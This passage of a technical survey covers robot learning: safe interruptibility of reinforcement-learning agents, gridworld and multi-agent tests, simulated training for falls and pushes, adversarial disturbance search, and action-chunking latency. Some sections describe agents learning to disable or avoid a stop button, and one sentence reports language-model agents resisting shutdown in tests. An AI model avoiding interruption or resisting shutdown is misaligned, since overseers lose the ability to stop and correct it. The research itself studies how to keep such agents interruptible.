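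Safe interruptibility is the property that interruptions during training do not teach the agent to avoid or seek them. Orseau and Armstrong's approach is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, so that it does not appear to be part of the task. They define an interruption policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, such as "stand still" or "back away from the cliff", and a function $I(s)$ that indicates whether to interrupt in state $s$. A schedule $\theta_t$ between 0 and 1 sets the probability that the agent obeys. It then acts according to

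$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + (1 - \theta_t I(s))\,\pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi$ is its ordinary policy. The agent is safely interruptible if, for any $I$ and any $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, there is a schedule rising to 1 under which $\pi$ still becomes as good as the best policy for a world without further interruptions.

#### A worked example

Suppose someone is chopping vegetables at the counter. The arm can carry the cup past them in three moves or take a six-move detour. The last move of either route earns 10, and $\gamma = 0.9$. On the short route, the person stops the arm at the second move half the time, and the attempt then earns nothing. Nobody stops it on the detour.

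Q-learning, a standard algorithm, uses the target

$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a'),$$

which assumes the best possible next action, whatever the agent actually did next. Sarsa, a close relative, uses

$$r_t + \gamma Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}),$$

where $a_{t+1}$ is the action the agent really took, even if somebody forced it to. Researchers call Q-learning off-policy, because it can learn about one policy while following another, and Sarsa on-policy.

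With exploratory moves left out, both algorithms value the detour at $0.9^5 \times 10 \approx 5.9$. On the short route, the final move is worth 10 and the second move, if the arm completes it, is worth 9. Q-learning therefore values the route at $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$ and chooses it. Sarsa averages over what happened at the second move and gets

$$0.9 \times (0.5 \times 9 + 0.5 \times 0) = 4.05.$$

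It takes the detour, where the person has never stopped it.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that unmodified Sarsa is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. During an interruption, the program calculates the target with an action drawn from the agent's ordinary policy instead of the forced action. In the example, this brings the value of the short route back to 8.1.

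Whether Sarsa's detour is a bad result depends on why the person kept stopping the arm. If the arm was coming too close to the knife, the detour is what the person wanted, while the Q-learning arm will keep returning to the same spot. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has specified the reward correctly, so a stop carries no information about how to do the task. That assumption may be reasonable for a warehouse robot in the rain. In a kitchen, people often stop a robot because of something its designer left out of the reward, and a safely interruptible agent learns nothing from those stops.

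#### Why the button must sometimes fail

Q-learning finds the right values only if the agent tries every action in every state repeatedly. An interruption that always succeeds could prevent this. If a person stopped a robot arm at the second move every time, the arm would never learn the value of the third.

One schedule that meets the condition depends on $n$, the number of visits to a state. The agent chooses a random action with probability $c/\sqrt{n}$, and $\theta = 1 - c'/\sqrt{n}$, where $c$ and $c'$ are constants between 0 and 1. Even under constant attempts to interrupt it, the agent explores without being interrupted with probability at least $cc'/n$. The sum of $1/n$ over all visits grows without limit, which is enough to ensure that the agent tries each action infinitely often.

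With $c' = 1$, an agent ignores the stop button with probability 1/10 on its hundredth visit to a state and 1/100 on its ten-thousandth. A smaller $c'$ makes the button more reliable but slows exploration. Few people would accept such a button on a machine that can hurt them, so an engineer would probably make it work every time and give up this part of the proof.

The Q-learning proof also assumes that the number of states is finite and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The second assumption fails once a robot has shattered a cup, because it can't undo the damage. Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker form of the result to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic, computable environment, but no computer could run that agent. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, can be made safely interruptible as easily.

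### Tests on grids and a problem with two cars

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of the idea. An agent must cross a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses a point at every step. One tile in a narrow corridor has a 50% chance of holding the agent there until the episode ends. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the tile, but reaching it takes extra steps. The agent scores highest by pressing the button, but the designers want it to ignore the button and accept the interruptions.

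Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network agents for a million steps each. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button. As the theory predicts, Rainbow, an off-policy relative of Q-learning, did not. However, they first had to change the program so that Rainbow learned from the action the interruption imposed rather than the one Rainbow had proposed.

In the kitchen example, suppose the person stops the arm but the program records "move forward" with a result of zero. The forward move then fails half the time in the recorded data, so Q-learning values it at 4.5. This lowers the value of the short route to 4.05, the same as under Sarsa. The guarantee therefore depends on how the robot logs interruptions. If a stop button cuts power to the motors without sending a signal to the learning program, even Q-learning can learn to avoid the button.

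Off-policy learning also has a drawback, which another of the gridworlds shows. The agent can drink a flask of whisky for a small reward, after which 90% of its moves are random. Rainbow drank it because it calculates values as if it could follow its best policy afterwards. A version with Sarsa's update learned to avoid the flask. A robot with a worn joint should likewise take its own unreliable movements into account, but it should ignore the stops that people impose, and neither algorithm makes this distinction by itself.

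When several agents learn together, each can also learn from interruptions to the others. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often brakes by hand, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, for fear of a collision. Bob's car gets more reward for driving fast and only a small penalty for following too closely, so it learns to tailgate. Adam is then afraid to brake even when it snows, although his brake still works.

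El Mhamdi and colleagues propose a definition for such cases, which requires that interruptions leave enough exploration and that the way each agent updates its values not depend on them. Q-learning meets this definition if every agent observes the actions of all the others, but not if each observes only its own, because interrupting one agent changes what another agent's actions appear to achieve. To fix this, they give the agents a signal that marks interruptions and delete the affected experience. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that deleting interrupted experience is likely to introduce a new bias, but El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that in their setting the remaining data have the same transition probabilities as data without interruptions.

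These results concern agents that learn by trial and error from a fixed reward. Agents built on language models, which learn differently, have sometimes resisted shutdown in tests.

### What happens to the body and the task

The theory takes the interruption policy, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, as given. Orseau and Armstrong's theorem holds for any such policy, including one that makes a robot drop what it is holding. A simulated agent on a grid can stop by staying in its square, but a robot arm has momentum and may be holding something hot. Whether its stopped position is safe depends on its brakes, its load and the people nearby, none of which appear in the definition.

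The definition also doesn't require the agent to be able to finish the interrupted task. It concerns the quality of the policy after unlimited training, so an agent could satisfy it and still drop the cup it was holding every time someone pressed the button. The off-switch gridworld doesn't test resumption either, because each interruption lasts until the end of the episode.

At the end of their paper, Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution. If an agent is interrupted at two o'clock every night, or is warned in advance, it should prepare, for instance by putting down a cup it is carrying. To do that, it has to predict the interruption and change its behaviour accordingly, but a safely interruptible agent learns to act as though it will never be interrupted again.

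## Training on pushes, falls and faults in simulation (since 2017)

Safe interruptibility is meant to keep a person's stop command from changing what an agent learns. But developers want robots to learn to cope with shoves, slips and failing motors by encountering many of them during training. Doing this on real robots is slow and breaks hardware. A simulator can knock over thousands of simulated robots at once and stand them up again without damage.

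No simulator matches reality exactly, however, and a policy trained in one often comes to depend on its inaccuracies. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) varied the simulated physics during training to reduce this dependence. Their policy, which used a robot arm to push objects across a surface, trained only in simulation but performed about as well on the real arm, even with large calibration errors.

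The general name for this method is domain randomisation. At the start of each episode, the program draws a set of physical properties $\lambda$, such as friction, masses and delays, from a distribution $P$. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average reward across all of these slightly different worlds:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\lambda \sim P}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, \pi, \lambda\Big]\right].$$

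*Stubborn* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a paper on humanoid control, lists typical ranges of 80% to 120% of the nominal value for the mass of each body part, 0.6 to 1.0 for static friction, and 0 to 20 milliseconds for the delay before a motor command takes effect. Such lists also include pushes. *ReLoco* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulates pushes on another humanoid by abruptly changing its velocity every 15 to 20 seconds, by up to 5 metres per second forwards or backwards and 3 sideways. These changes often throw the robot to the ground.

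A policy can handle such a range of conditions in two ways. It can learn one behaviour that works tolerably everywhere, such as a cautious gait for both dry and slippery floors. Or it can use some form of memory to infer the current conditions from the last few seconds and adjust. Memory caused trouble in cloned policies because they could score well on recordings by repeating the last action. Reinforcement learning encourages that shortcut less, since a robot that stands still when it should be moving receives no reward.

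### OpenAI's robot hand

The best-known early test of this idea was a five-fingered robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained the hand's policy entirely in simulation. Ordinary software computed the sequence of moves to solve the cube, and the policy had to carry them out without dropping it.

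The team had set the randomisation ranges by hand in earlier work, but this time a program set them, using a method called automatic domain randomisation. Each property $\lambda_i$ has a lower and an upper limit, which both start at a value measured on the real hand. The program repeatedly picks one property, fixes it at one of its limits, and tests the policy there. The limit moves outwards if average performance is above a set threshold, and back in if it is below a second, lower threshold. This keeps the policy training on a range that it can just about manage.

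On a simpler task, turning a block to one orientation after another, the team compared two policies trained for the same amount of time. In simulation, the policy with manually set ranges averaged 42.5 successes out of a possible 50, and the one with automatic ranges averaged 40.5. On the real hand, the averages were 2.7 and 13.3, a difference that the simulated scores did not predict.

The full cube task required 43 moves, 26 face rotations and 17 flips of the whole cube. After several months of training, equivalent to about 13,000 years of experience, the best policy completed at least half of the sequence in six of ten real trials and all of it in two. In those trials, sensors built into the cube measured the angles of its faces. When cameras measured the angles instead, the policy got halfway in two trials and never finished.

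The researchers also disturbed the real hand while it worked, in ways the policy had not been trained on. They put a rubber glove on it, strapped fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy could still make several rotations and flips under each condition, but the researchers did not measure how much its performance dropped, so the demonstrations are weak evidence of reliability.

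#### Wiping the memory and disabling a joint

Akkaya and colleagues measured the effects of interruptions in simulation. In each of 10,000 trials, the policy had to flip the cube 50 times, and the program changed something after the tenth flip and again after the thirtieth. Without interference, the first flip was the slowest, and the time per flip then fell by about 1.6 seconds, to roughly 4 seconds. Akkaya and colleagues attribute the speedup to the policy's memory, a set of numbers that the network updates at every step. A small separate network used these numbers to predict whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were no better than chance at the start of a trial, but more than 80% were correct after a few seconds.

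Erasing the policy's memory slowed the next flip, but later flips became faster again. The policy rarely dropped the cube as a result, because the cube was already sitting securely in the hand. Changing the physics during a trial was riskier, because the memory still reflected the old physics and the policy sometimes failed by acting on it.

When the program disabled a random joint, the failure rate jumped, then gradually fell as the policy adjusted, but it stayed slightly above the rate in trials where the joint was disabled from the start. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy's memory may have fixed some of its contents too early, or that the policy needed more time with the fault. All the timings include only trials that reached 50 flips, so they don't show how fast the policy readjusted in trials that failed earlier.

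On the real hand, the policy also seemed more likely to drop the cube after being stuck on a difficult rotation for a while. The researchers did not quantify this, but suspect that several seconds of watching a nearly motionless cube had pushed information about flips out of the policy's memory. If they are right, a pause could cause similar forgetting in any policy that learns about an object by moving it.

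### Legged robots and the teacher-student method

Legged robots benefited more, and much of the early work on them used ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. Hwangbo and colleagues (2019) trained it in simulation to run and to get up (*Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*). They then placed the real robot in nine random poses, including one nearly upside down and some in which it lay on its own legs, and it righted itself every time. Earlier recovery motions had needed laborious tuning by hand. Lee, Hwangbo and Hutter (2019) tested recovery more than 100 times on the real robot (*Robust Recovery Controller for a Quadrupedal Robot using Deep Reinforcement Learning*). It succeeded in over 97% of the tests and needed less than five seconds.

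Rough ground was harder, because the right step depends on things that the robot cannot measure directly, such as how slippery a stone is. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), whose first author was also Lee, introduced a method to four-legged walking that many later projects adopted. It works as follows:

1. In simulation, reinforcement learning trains a teacher policy, which receives exact information that no real robot has, such as the friction under its feet and the shape of the ground.
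2. A second policy, the student, receives only what the robot's own sensors can provide, as a history of recent measurements.
3. Training adjusts the student until its actions match those that the teacher would take in the same situation.
4. The real robot runs the student alone.

Suppose the robot walks onto wet leaves and its feet slide a little at each landing. The teacher receives a low friction value and shortens its steps. The student receives no friction value, so it can match the teacher only by using its recent joint movements, which reflect the slide. According to the survey *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), the student builds an internal representation of its surroundings in this way, and the 2020 controller crossed rough terrain better than conventional methods based on optimisation. The student still has to survive the first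 slip without this information, because its joint movements don't reflect the slippery surface until a foot lands on it.

The same method works for faults. *PA-LOCO* (2024), a paper on walking under disturbances, describes earlier research in which the teacher's extra information included data on motor failures, so the student learned to detect a failing motor from its effect on movement.

The student learns by imitation but avoids the worst problem of imitation learning, because its expert is a program that can provide the right action for any state the student reaches, as often as necessary. DAgger needed these corrections too, but people found them hard to supply. Akkaya and colleagues used this method to transfer an existing hand policy's skills to a new network. The student controlled the simulated hand while the teacher supplied the actions to copy.

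In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), Miki and colleagues added sensors that measure the height of the ground ahead. These let the robot prepare for a step before touching it, but they can be wrong, for instance when they measure deep snow as solid ground. The review *Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion* (2022) explains that the policy learns how much of this information to use. A network combines the height measurements with readings from the legs, and training includes noise in the heights. The policy is therefore trained for the loss or corruption of one sense, and an engineer does not have to write a rule for when the height measurements are unreliable.

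### Getting up, and why many policies cannot

Humanoids fall more easily than four-legged robots, and getting up is a separate skill for them. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) explains why the usual training method for walking did not carry over to this skill. Walking repeats a cycle and touches the ground only with the feet. To get up, a robot may have to roll over and push with its elbows or knees, in an order that training must discover, and a simple reward for being upright gives almost no guidance during these steps. The resulting controller enabled a Unitree G1, a small commercial humanoid, to get up from its back and its front on six kinds of ground. In a real-robot test of *HiFAR* (2025), another getting-up controller, all 40 attempts succeeded, 20 from the back and 20 from the front.

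A robot that can get up from a prepared pose may still be unable to recover in the middle of a task. Two features of ordinary training make this recovery harder to learn.

#### Training that stops at the fall

A program that trains a robot to walk or dance normally ends the episode as soon as the robot falls. This saves computing time, but the policy gets no practice at what to do after a fall.

Yang and colleagues let simulated episodes continue for a random time after a failure. Once the robot's height is off by more than 25 centimetres or its orientation by more than 90 degrees, the program ends the episode with a probability of only 0.005 at each step. At 50 steps a second, this gives the robot four seconds on average to recover:

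$$\frac{1}{0.005} = 200 \text{ steps}, \qquad \frac{200}{50} = 4 \text{ seconds}.$$

They tested the policy on one dance, with 40 simulated pushes that each changed the robot's velocity by 5 metres per second. By the stricter of two criteria, the policy recovered from 90% of the pushes, compared with 55% for a version trained without this grace period.

A third version gave the robot a fixed limit of 200 steps to get back within bounds. It scored even higher, at 97.5%, but the robot sometimes stood still while the dance moved on past a difficult passage, then joined in again, and the test counted this as recovery. A robot that skipped a step of a kitchen task after a bump could pass a similar test. When the penalty was removed altogether, so that episodes never ended because of a failure, the policies followed the dance less accurately and seemed biased towards easier movements.

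Other teams devote part of training to recovering from falls. In *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026), about 15% of the simulated robots start in random poses, and their episodes continue until they have had time to stand up. Fu and colleagues start half of all episodes at some point in a getting-up motion. At first, they also pull the robot up by its head with a force of 400 newtons, nearly two-thirds of its weight. Once the robot gets up in more than 80% of attempts, they gradually reduce the force to zero. The robot trained this way was getting up unaided after about 1,900 rounds of training, while training without the pull took almost 17,000 rounds to first pass 80% success.

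#### Chasing a motion that has moved on

The second problem affects policies that copy a recorded movement. At every moment, such a policy receives the pose the robot should have, and its reward depends on how closely the robot matches it. After a fall, the target pose may be standing on one leg, and no small movement brings a robot on its back any closer to that pose. The policy may then make large, fast movements towards a pose it cannot reach.

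*StableMimic* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery from falls by knocking a simulated G1 over 100 times. A policy trained only to track motions never recovered, and its limbs travelled an average of 39 metres in the three seconds after each fall. The paper's own policy, which was also trained to get up, recovered every time, and its limbs travelled 14 metres. The speed that the limbs exceeded only 5% of the time was 8.6 metres per second for the tracking policy and 4.9 for the paper's policy. Limbs moving as fast as the tracking policy's would endanger anyone standing nearby. The tracking policy was given a fixed target pose, so the test shows the harm done by an unreachable target but doesn't measure how much worse a moving target would be.

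To keep a fallen robot from chasing the dance motion, Wu and colleagues combine two sub-networks, one for following the motion and one for recovery. A third network takes only the robot's own movements and orientation as input and sets the weight given to each. During practice falls, the reward is based on a human getting-up motion instead of the dance. The deployed policy never receives the getting-up motion as a target. Once the robot is back on its feet, the program shifts the dance to the robot's current position so that it does not rush back to its old one. Wu and colleagues show recoveries on the real G1 but give no success rate.

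A policy trained to follow a single recorded getting-up motion can fail when the robot starts in a different pose. Fu and colleagues trained one that succeeded in all 1,000 simulated trials that began in poses from the recording, but in 49.7% of 1,000 trials that began in random fallen poses. Their main policy, which was rewarded for moving like the recordings in general but did not have to match their timing, got up from 98.3% of the same random poses.

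### How well humanoids now recover

Fu and colleagues probably ran the most complete trials on a real robot, kicking a 64.5-kilogram humanoid called Tiangong 3.0 and reporting every attempt.

| What the robot was doing | Kicks | Stayed up | Fell, got up and resumed | Hardware protection cut in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 47 | 5 | 34 | 8 |
| Walking | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Running | 11 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

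The robot recovered whenever the policy stayed in control. Getting up took between two and three seconds on average, depending on how it had landed. In 9 of the 68 attempts, the robot's own protection system shut it down on impact, before the policy could act. Simulated success rates don't include this kind of failure. Nobody measured the force of the kicks, so the results don't show how hard a kick the robot can take.

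*Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) reports that a simulated robot controlled by a learned policy got up in 93.4% of 10,000 trials, which began in positions such as kneeling, sitting and lying on the back. Most failures occurred when the robot wedged itself into a position it could not get out of in time. When the robot was pushed with 300 newtons or more, the same policy made it brace itself with its hands before straightening up.

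Extra weight makes it much harder for a humanoid to get up after a fall. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), a simulated robot got up in about 76% of attempts with a 10-kilogram load, but in 21% with 20 kilograms. With the same increase in load, the success rate of HoST, an earlier getting-up controller, dropped from 78% to 5%. A humanoid that does very well in tests with empty hands may therefore stay down if it falls while carrying something heavy.

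These robots get up after a fall without being told to. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, the command to run stayed active throughout the fall, and the robot started running again once it was up. The designers intended this, but it means that someone who pushes a robot over to stop it has about two seconds before it stands up again. Better recovery therefore makes the robot harder to stop by hand, unless the stop also cancels the command or cuts the power.

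### Searching for the push that works

Random pushes can miss rare sequences that make a robot fall, both in training and in testing. Suppose a robot falls only if ten successive pushes each come from a specific quarter of all directions. The chance of such a sequence occurring at random is $(1/4)^{10}$, or about one in a million, so a thousand random tests will almost certainly miss it.

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for sequences of disturbances that make a robot fail by training a second policy, the adversary, to produce them. The adversary is penalised for every moment the robot stays up and rewarded when the robot tilts, shakes or overloads its motors. Its training also favours smooth disturbances, because sudden jumps between extremes would be unrealistic.

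They first attacked a simple walking policy for ANYmal. The robot walked on flat ground in simulation while the adversary pushed its body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. The adversary toppled the robot every time, while four standard tests with random pushes of the same strength caused no falls in 1,000 trials. The researchers also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the robot using a joystick, and only three succeeded. The fastest took 4 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for a version of the adversary with similarly limited information and speed.

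The second target was the policy by Miki and colleagues, which had served in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in tunnels and caves. This time the adversary could change the walking command, falsify the robot's orientation estimate by up to 3 degrees, and pull at its feet with up to 15 newtons. Any two of these together made the robot fall, but none did alone. The researchers repeated the attack on the real robot with only false commands and orientation errors. It lost its balance on flat ground, and they stopped it before it hit the floor. With orientation errors of at most 2 degrees, it stayed up. Even without an attack, the robot's orientation estimate was at times wrong by almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor, which is close to the damaging level.

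A combination of small faults is thus more dangerous than the single large shove shown in most demonstrations. But the faults are unlikely to occur by accident in exactly the order that causes a fall, so these results don't mean that the robot would often fall in ordinary use.

Ordinary domain randomisation helped only partly. A policy trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons withstood stronger attacks than one trained without them, but an adversary limited to the same force could still make it fall. Retraining on the attacks worked better. Shi and colleagues trained the policy from the underground contest further, exposing it to the adversary 5% of the time. Newly trained adversaries then failed to topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and it followed commands about as accurately as before. They warn that a much larger share of attacks can make a robot overcautious.

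A policy that survives one attack may still have weaknesses, since each search tends to settle on a single strategy. In one experiment, the researchers trained the simple walker against pushes whose sideways component was always to the same side. The next adversary pushed it the other way, and it fell. *Keep on Going* (2025) extends the comparison to humanoids, with a similar result. The learned attacks defeated policies trained with ordinary randomisation, while policies trained against attacks also coped with random disturbances.

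### Why walking gained more than handling objects

For a walking robot, a developer can describe most disturbances with a few numbers. Fu and colleagues describe a push with three numbers, the sudden changes in forward, sideways and turning speed. The simulator draws these numbers from wide ranges, so it covers pushes from a hip, a boot or a door without modeling any of those objects. A few numbers can't describe everything that might happen to a cup the robot is handling. The cup can slip, roll behind the toaster or break, or somebody can take it away, and each case needs a different response.

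The physics is also easier to simulate accurately. The humanoid policies of Fu and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues rely on measurements of the robot's joint angles, rotation and tilt. The robot's body is the same in every building, so developers can measure it once and randomise the simulation around the result. Akkaya and colleagues mention that Hwangbo's team used data from real motors to model how the robot's joints respond. By contrast, Akkaya's team concluded that they could not simulate the Rubik's cube accurately, even though it was a single object with a known shape. Kitchens contain hundreds of objects, and a policy that works from camera images also needs realistic images of them all.

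Any simulator can be reset without human effort, whether the robot has fallen or dropped a cup. Training for walking could move almost entirely into simulation, so it benefits from these resets. But most large robot policies learn to handle objects from recordings of real people, where somebody has to pick up each dropped cup.

Finally, a fall does not change a walking robot's task. The command to walk forward at one metre per second still applies, and a program can check in one line whether the robot has got up, by testing whether its torso is high and upright. If the same push makes a humanoid drop the cup it was carrying to the dishwasher, the old command no longer fits. The walking policy can get the robot back on its feet within three seconds, but it can then continue to the dishwasher without the cup.

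## Committing to several actions at once (since 2023)

Recent humanoid policies choose a new command about fifty times a second, but most policies that handle objects now choose commands far less often. From each observation, they predict a sequence of actions, called an action chunk, and the robot carries out some or all of it before the policy processes another observation. The practice spread after *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT).

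### Why fewer decisions helped

ACT controlled two inexpensive arms in tasks such as pushing a battery into a remote control, where an error of a few millimetres ruins the attempt. The policy used four camera images and the current joint positions to predict target positions for both arms over the next $k$ steps. With $k = 100$, a 400-step task takes four decisions instead of 400, so the policy has fewer chances to drift into an unfamiliar state.

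Chunks also help with demonstrators' hesitations, which can teach a policy to freeze. Zhao and colleagues saw earlier methods stop indefinitely in this way. A chunk of 100 actions lasts two seconds, so one that starts during a brief hesitation also contains the movement that follows. The policy therefore doesn't need a record of past actions, which could lead to causal confusion.

They trained a separate policy for each chunk length on two simulated tasks, passing a cube between grippers and fitting a peg into a socket. Average success was 1% with single actions and 44% with chunks of 100, then fell slightly at 200 and 400. At 400, the robot carried out almost the whole task from its first observation. The drop was probably small because nothing in these tasks moved unless the robot moved it.

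Later experiments by Park and Levine suggest that reduced drift may not be the main reason for the gain, but the gain was large enough that action chunks became standard in VLAs.

### How late a response can come

While a robot carries out a chunk, its joint controllers still correct small deviations, but they move the joints towards positions that the policy set earlier. A new event can change those target positions only after the policy has computed new actions from a new observation.

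Let $s$ be the number of actions the robot carries out per chunk, called the execution horizon, and let $d$ be the inference delay in steps. Suppose the robot computes the next chunk while it is still moving. If a cup slips just before an observation, the response starts $d$ steps later, but if it slips just after one, the robot must wait $s$ steps for the next observation and the response starts after $s + d$ steps. At 50 steps a second, with $s = 25$ and $d = 5$, the response starts 100 to 600 milliseconds after the slip.

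Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, derive the same range. Since an event is equally likely at any point in the cycle, they treat the response time as uniformly distributed, which gives an average here of $100 + 500/2 = 350$ milliseconds. If the robot stands still while it computes, each cycle is 100 milliseconds longer, so the range becomes 100 to 700 milliseconds and the average 400. Computing while moving therefore shortens the average response by only 50 milliseconds, half the inference delay.

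Carrying out fewer actions per chunk saves much more, as the last row shows:

| How the robot runs | Earliest response | Average | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits while computing, 25 actions per chunk | 100 ms | 400 ms | 700 ms |
| Computes while moving, 25 actions per chunk | 100 ms | 350 ms | 600 ms |
| Computes while moving, 5 actions per chunk | 100 ms | 150 ms | 200 ms |

In the worst case, an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 30 centimetres before it responds in the second row of the table, and 10 centimetres in the third. The response times are measured to the first action that takes the event into account, even if that action is wrong.

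Five actions is the minimum in this example, because with fewer, the robot would run out of actions before the next chunk was ready. A slower computer raises the minimum. Lu and colleagues measured an inference delay of 80 milliseconds for $\pi_{0.5}$, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, on a fast graphics card, and 303 milliseconds on a cheaper one. At 30 steps a second, with the shortest workable horizon, the average response took 130 milliseconds on the first card and 470 on the second.

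### Real-time chunking

Computing new chunks as often as possible can also cause problems, because successive chunks may call for incompatible movements. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of an arm that is passing above an obstacle when a new chunk directs it below. Switching between the two chunks jerks the arm. Averaging them, as ACT does with overlapping chunks, can steer it into the obstacle. When Black and colleagues tried averaging on a real robot with an extra delay of 100 milliseconds, the arms shook so badly that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

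Their own method, real-time chunking, makes each new chunk continue the old one. With chunks of 50 actions, $s = 25$ and $d = 5$, it works as follows:

1. After 25 actions of the current chunk, the program takes a new observation and starts computing the next chunk. The robot keeps moving through the 25 old actions that remain.
2. The robot will carry out the first five of these before the new chunk is ready. The program freezes them, so the new chunk has to start with the same five actions.
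3. The other 20 old actions can still change. The program pulls the new chunk towards them with a weight that falls from 0.88 for the first to 0.17 in the middle and almost 0 for the last.
4. The final 25 actions lie beyond the end of the old chunk, so the policy generates them without any such pull.
5. When the computation finishes, the robot switches to the sixth action of the new chunk.

The pull is possible because a flow-matching policy produces a chunk gradually, starting from random numbers and refining them over several passes. At each pass, the program estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old actions and shifts the numbers to reduce the weighted difference. The technique comes from software that fills in missing parts of pictures, and it needs no retraining.

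Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking with $\pi_{0.5}$ on six two-armed tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and making a bed. The robot's rate of progress did not fall when they added delays of up to 200 milliseconds, whereas a robot that waited between chunks slowed steadily as the delay grew. Even with the waiting time subtracted, real-time chunking finished tasks sooner, apparently because the robot made fewer mistakes and retried less.

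#### Why a smooth join can still be slow

If the cup slips just after an observation, the robot still takes the 600 milliseconds calculated above to respond. It may take slightly longer, since the extra computation raised the model's delay from 76 to 97 milliseconds in these tests. If the cup slips just before an observation, the new chunk can take the slip into account, but the method pulls the chunk's first usable actions strongly towards a carrying motion planned when the cup was still in the gripper.

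Smooth joins help indirectly by making short execution horizons usable. In throwing, catching and balancing tasks that the researchers set up in the Kinetix simulator, success with real-time chunking rose steadily as the execution horizon $s$ shrank.

Zoellner, O'Mahoney and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Real-Time Flow Policies via Asynchronous Distribution Alignment*, identify a less obvious drawback of training a policy to continue from the frozen actions, as one version of real-time chunking does. Suppose that people in the demonstrations pass an obstacle on either side, and that anyone who starts to veer left keeps going left. A policy that receives only the current image may produce actions that pass on either side. One that also receives frozen actions veering left learns to continue left, even where it could still go right.

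Let $O^-$ be the earlier observation, $P$ the frozen actions, $O^+$ the observation at the switch and $U$ the actions that follow. If the frozen actions fully determine what the robot observes at the switch, the average divergence between the two policies' learning targets is

$$I(U;\, O^-, P \mid O^+),$$

the information that the past provides about the next actions once the current observation is known. It is zero only if the demonstrators' choices depended on the current scene alone.

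Zoellner and colleagues therefore train the policy to predict what the original VLA would do at the moment of the switch. The policy prepares several continuations in advance, and a small network uses the newest observation to select one. On RoboMimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, this kept about 80% of the original VLA's success, about 30 percentage points more than existing methods that compute while the robot moves. The selection is quick, but all the continuations were prepared before the newest observation. If the cup fell in the meantime, they may all have been planned as if it were still in the gripper.

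### Other ways to respond sooner

*FASTER* shortens the inference delay itself. The first actions of a chunk depend closely on the current scene and are easier to predict than later ones, so the policy finishes the first action in one refinement pass instead of the usual ten. It sends that action to the robot immediately and refines the others while the robot moves. The policy must still process the images and the instruction first, which limits the gain. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the average response time fell from 130 to 112 milliseconds on the fast card and from 470 to 372 on the cheaper one. X-VLA, another model, spends more of its time on refinement, and its average on the cheaper card fell from 600 to 229 milliseconds. In a table-tennis test, a robot that waited between chunks failed to respond to incoming balls, and *FASTER* scored highest of the four methods on both cards.

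*VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) leaves the delay in place and corrects for the robot's movement during it. The actions the robot will carry out while the program computes are already set, so the program can add them to the current joint positions and give the policy the position the arm should have when the new chunk begins. The camera image is still the old one. Policies tend to rely on images and neglect joint positions, so the training pairs one image with several later positions and the matching actions for each.

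At a delay of four steps in Kinetix, this raised success from 51.2% with plain switching between chunks to 81.7%. In that test, however, the simulator calculated the robot's future state, which a real robot cannot rely on. On a real arm, the method returned 11 of 20 table-tennis serves, while real-time chunking, plain switching and waiting returned none. Tang and colleagues also report worst-case responses up to 11.8 times faster than those of a waiting robot. Most of that difference arises because the waiting robot carries out 25 actions between computations, while theirs computes continuously. The method handles interruptions poorly because its predicted position is wrong if someone grabs the arm during the computation.

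Training can also prepare a policy for delay without predicting anything. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws a random delay for each round of training and ignores errors in the actions the robot would have skipped. This adds no computing time when the robot runs.

#### Correcting every action

A small network can respond much sooner than a large one. The A2C2 method, from *Leave No Observation Behind* (Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025), adds a small network that runs at every control step alongside the large policy. The network takes the newest observation, the action the large policy planned for this step and that action's position in the chunk, and outputs a correction to add to the action. It is trained on the original demonstrations to predict the difference between what the person did and what the large policy had predicted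 some steps earlier.

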